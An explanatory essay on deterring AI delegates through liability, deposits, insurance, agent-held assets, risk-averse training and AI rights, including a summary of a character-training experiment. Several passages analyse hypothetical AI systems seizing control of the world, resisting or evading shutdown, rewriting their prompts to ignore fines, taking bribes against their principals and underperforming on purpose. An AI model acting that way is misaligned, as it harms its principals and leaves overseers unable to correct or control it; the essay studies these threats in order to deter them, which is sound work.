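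An AI delegate's promises can be worth something even though it has nothing to lose, if the other side can sue the principal. Strictly speaking, agency law doesn't apply to an AI delegate, because agency requires both sides to consent and software can't. But courts can reach a similar result. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" said, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

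The law also puts pressure on human delegates directly, since they can become personally liable for a deal if they exceed their authority or hide that they have a principal. An AI delegate has no money to pay such a claim and no reason to fear one. Desai and Riedl would replace these penalties with controls in the software the delegate uses to do business. For example, a payment system could reject any order above the delegate's limit, which is more reliable than punishing a person afterwards.

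Contracts are only part of the problem, because a delegate can also harm people who never dealt with it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several ways American courts could assign liability for such harm. A principal may be liable for choosing an unsuitable AI agent, for failing to supervise it, or simply because the agent was working for it. The developer may be liable for a defective product, usually whether or not it was careless. If several companies' agents caused the harm together and nobody can separate their contributions, a court may hold each company responsible for all of it.

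Liability gives somebody a reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and removes a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 100. A principal who would have to pay the whole loss saves 10 on average, so the precaution is worthwhile. But if the delegate belongs to a shell company with assets of only 30, the precaution saves the company just 3, so the company won't take it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

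The incentive also fails if the victim can't find anyone to sue. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), call an AI agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Its owner may have died, or may live in a country such as North Korea. The agent may also have created other agents, which created others in turn. If victims can identify the owner only a third of the time, even a rich owner saves 3.3 by taking the precaution.

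Finally, nobody can take precautions against something they couldn't have foreseen. Thousands of people run open-source agents with much the same setup. If one of these agents does something bizarre, its owner was no more careless than the rest. Making that owner pay would compensate the victim. It wouldn't encourage any specific precaution, but it might lead people to use such agents less, or only for safer tasks.

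Liability can also put developers' interests in conflict with users'. A developer that pays for broken promises but gets no share of the profit from good deals has a reason to train delegates to promise too little.

### Money set aside in advance

With a deposit, the victim doesn't have to find the principal or hope that it is solvent. Suppose a delegate could gain 20 for its principal by breaking a promise. A deposit of more than 20 is enough to prevent this if every breach is detected, and more than 40 is enough if half of them are.

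Deposits tie up money, so most drivers carry insurance instead. An insurer of AI agents could charge more for risky ones, which would reward care. But insurance can also make people careless, and it works only if an agent's record follows the agent. Suppose a breach that gains 20 would raise the premium by 3 a year for ten years. The total of 30 would deter the breach, unless the agent could start again under a new name for 5. In general, the penalty can't exceed the cost of a new identity, and software can acquire identities cheaply.

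The money could also belong to the agent. In 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can hold an entity accountable if it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Cowen and Pearson ask whether requiring untethered agents to hold assets would solve this problem. Their essay is an untested thought experiment, and they don't present it as a recommendation.

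They argue that the agent would need a lasting identity, a use for money, and assets that courts can seize. Identity is the hardest of these, because an AI agent is typically a short program that repeatedly calls a language model, and its owner can change the program, the model or the stored memories at any time. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation". An AI would act through the corporation by signing with a secret digital key, and any fine would fall on the corporation's assets. But Cowen and Pearson point out that whatever system made the decision could act without signing, spread its wealth over many corporations, or give the key away. They would therefore make it hard to operate unregistered, mainly by allowing computing power to be sold only to registered agents.

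The best reason to think that an untethered agent would value money is that it needs computing power to run, and computing power costs money. But the agent might still defeat a scheme of fines and bribes by rewriting its own prompt to ignore them. Governments use the same tactic when they refuse to pay ransoms, accepting a worse result in some cases so that nobody has a reason to threaten them.

Cowen and Pearson expect financial penalties to restrain agents that already behave well most of the time, as speeding tickets restrain most drivers, but not to restrain malicious agents. They also worry that an agent might treat a fine as worth paying, as one of the purchasing agents in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

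### An AI that prefers a sure $40

Developers could also change how much an AI cares about losing what it has. Thornley and MacAskill make the case for this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that they would choose $40 for certain over a half-chance of $100. In their main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars values it at

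u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 gives the AI 0.63 units of utility, and the next $100 adds only 0.23. No amount of money is worth more than 1 unit. A sure $40 is worth 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.32, so the AI takes the $40.

The proposal is meant mainly for AI systems that turn out to have bad goals. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of the world and will have nothing if it fails. If no outcome can be worth more than 1 to it, the attempt is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, a promise of $394 is worth slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be promised more than half the universe to cooperate.

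Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of being paid $394. No payment would deter an AI that was nearly certain of winning. Thornley and MacAskill answer that earlier or less powerful systems would be less certain of winning, and that people could pay those systems to help make later ones safe.

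The same preferences make an ordinary delegate easier to deter. Suppose the payoffs in the threat game are the delegate's own money, and it gains $20 by crossing if it isn't punished and loses $40 if it is. A delegate with this utility function stays back if the chance of punishment is above 27 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for one that values every dollar equally. If the sums are ten times larger, a 1.6 per cent chance is enough to deter it, but being so easy to deter also makes it easy to extort.

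It is also a weak bargainer. If the seller's delegate treats the price of the asset as its own money, the Nash product in the original sale becomes (1 − e^(−0.01p))(100 − p), which peaks at a price of about $44 instead of $50. The effect is much larger when more money is involved. If the asset is worth $10,000 to the buyer, the price falls from $5,000 to about $457. Once the delegate stands to get a few hundred dollars, a higher price adds almost nothing to its satisfaction, but a failed deal would lose it nearly all the satisfaction it could get at any price.

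Thornley and MacAskill reply that the right payments can cancel this effect. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that cautious traders will take risks with the fund's money. The seller in the $10,000 sale could pay the delegate

−100 ln(1 − p/20,000)

dollars for a price of p. This comes to $28.77 at a price of $5,000 and $69.31 at $10,000. On the delegate's scale, these payments are worth 0.25 and 0.5, so it values the higher price exactly twice as much, and the Nash solution returns to $5,000. This works only if the delegate's utility function is known precisely, which is unlikely with current training methods.

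### What a stated bank balance can show

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train risk-averse preferences into two Gemma and two Qwen language models. They wrote a list of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the utility function. They put this list in the prompt of a copy of each model, then trained the original to give similar answers without the list. The training used open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance and charity, not the format of the main test.

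In the test, the prompt told the model that it had its own bank account and could spend the money however it liked. In one question, the balance was $70,000, and the model had to choose between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble failed, it would lose the whole balance. The second gamble is worth far more on average, but a model with the intended preferences picks the first because the chance of losing everything is 14 per cent rather than 22 per cent.

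All four models made mostly cautious choices when the list was in their prompt. After training, both Gemma models did nearly as well without it, while the Qwen models improved much less. The researchers also changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision in a longer task or replacing the percentages with words such as "likely". In these formats, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent correct, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the test's kind of question. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better.

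Some side effects would matter in a negotiation. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down gambles that were only just worth taking. The Gemma models also became slightly more cautious with a user's money. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards on a standard questionnaire. If that carries over to bargaining, they would settle for less, because an impatient side gets a smaller share.

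None of these bank accounts existed, so the results show that training can change which gambles a model chooses when it is told that the money is its own. They don't show that the model wants money, or that the threat of losing it would stop the model from breaking a rule. The size of the balance shouldn't matter, since an agent with exactly this utility function makes the same choice with $70,000 in the bank as with $7 million.

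To test deterrence, researchers would need to deduct money from a real account when the model breaks a rule. As with the audits in the blackmail experiments, they would also have to vary the size of the penalty while holding everything else fixed, to rule out that the model is only treating the penalty as a hint about how to behave.

### Rights that an AI could lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has its own goals but no rights. As Cowen and Pearson summarise the argument, such an AI has no lawful way to pursue its goals and knows that humans who catch it pursuing them unlawfully will want to shut it down, so its best strategy is to disempower or destroy humans. Rights, including the right to own property, would give it a peaceful alternative and something to lose.

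Suppose the AI values complete control at 10, has an even chance of seizing it, and gets nothing if it fails, so an attempt is worth 5. The AI attacks if obedience is worth only 1, but not if owning property and trading with people is worth 6. This depends on its rights being secure. If the AI sees more than a one-in-six chance that humans will confiscate everything, peace is worth less than 5 and it attacks.

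Rights that humans can withdraw at will are a poor deterrent, but secure rights are hard to take back if the policy turns out to be a mistake. Neither kind deters a delegate that pursues only its principal's goals, because it has no use for property of its own.

Milei suggests that bankruptcy or forced liquidation would deter an AI that values its survival. Cowen and Pearson are more wary of threatening to shut an AI down, because once it has broken a rule punishable by shutdown, it has nothing left to lose. A fine would still leave it a future to protect. Repeated shutdowns might also select for the systems that are best at evading them, much as antibiotics do with resistant bacteria.

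### A delegate with interests of its own

Kolt (2026) objects in *Governing AI Agents* to controlling AI agents by giving them human-like interests. An agent that values its own money may act against its principal. Suppose the seller's delegate keeps a 10 per cent commission and expects to sell the asset for 50, earning 5. The buyer secretly offers it 6 to accept a price of 30. The delegate would then earn 9, the buyer would pay a total of 36 instead of 50, and the seller would keep 27 after commission instead of 45. A delegate with no use for money would have no reason to take the bribe. The law forbids human delegates to profit in this way, and Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's remark that programming AI to care about its own resources would create the conflicts that agency law exists to solve.

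Thornley and MacAskill answer that AI systems may come to want resources whatever developers intend, because resources help with almost any goal. On this view, developers can only shape the desire. They add that outsiders would find it hard to bribe a risk-averse AI, since it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its own principal to a 50 per cent chance of any sum from a stranger. This protection fails if the stranger pays in advance. The rest of their reply is strong for an AI that already has its own goals, but much weaker for a delegate that has shown no sign of wanting anything for itself.

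Kolt's second objection is that an agent that values its freedom may resist shutdown, which would remove one of the main safeguards against misconduct. Cowen and Pearson prefer to rely on fines instead of shutdown, but this only partly answers the objection. An agent that pays for its own computing power can't run without money, so a large enough fine is also a threat to shut it down.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents do harm through incompetence as well as disloyalty. Thornley and MacAskill's payments could discourage an AI from underperforming on purpose, but they wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, such as a customer-service agent misstating its company's policy. Liability is more useful here, since a principal who has to pay for mistakes can test the delegate, restrict its authority or choose a better model.

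### Choosing between them

| Where the loss falls | Whom it deters | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Liable people and firms | Those whom courts can find, who can pay and who could have prevented the harm | Developers may want more caution than users do |
| Deposits, insurance and agent-held assets | Principals who put up money, and AI agents that value theirs and can't change identity | Insured principals may become careless, and agents with money may take bribes |
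| An AI trained to be risk-averse | AI systems with goals of their own that doubt they would win a confrontation | The delegate may settle too cheaply to protect its own gains |
| An AI with rights | AI systems with goals of their own that trust people to respect those rights | The AI may use its rights against its principal or to resist shutdown |

Liability backed by a deposit is the better choice for a delegate that follows its instructions. The delegate only needs to take its principal's losses into account, and nobody has to give it desires of its own. Giving an AI its own stake makes more sense when it has no principal or already pursues goals other than its principal's.

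Developers may not know which kind of AI they have built. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to make AIs risk-averse would do little harm in a faithful delegate if its principal could correct for the timid bargaining. Giving AIs property and rights as a precaution is riskier, since an AI that turned out to be hostile could use them against the people who granted them.
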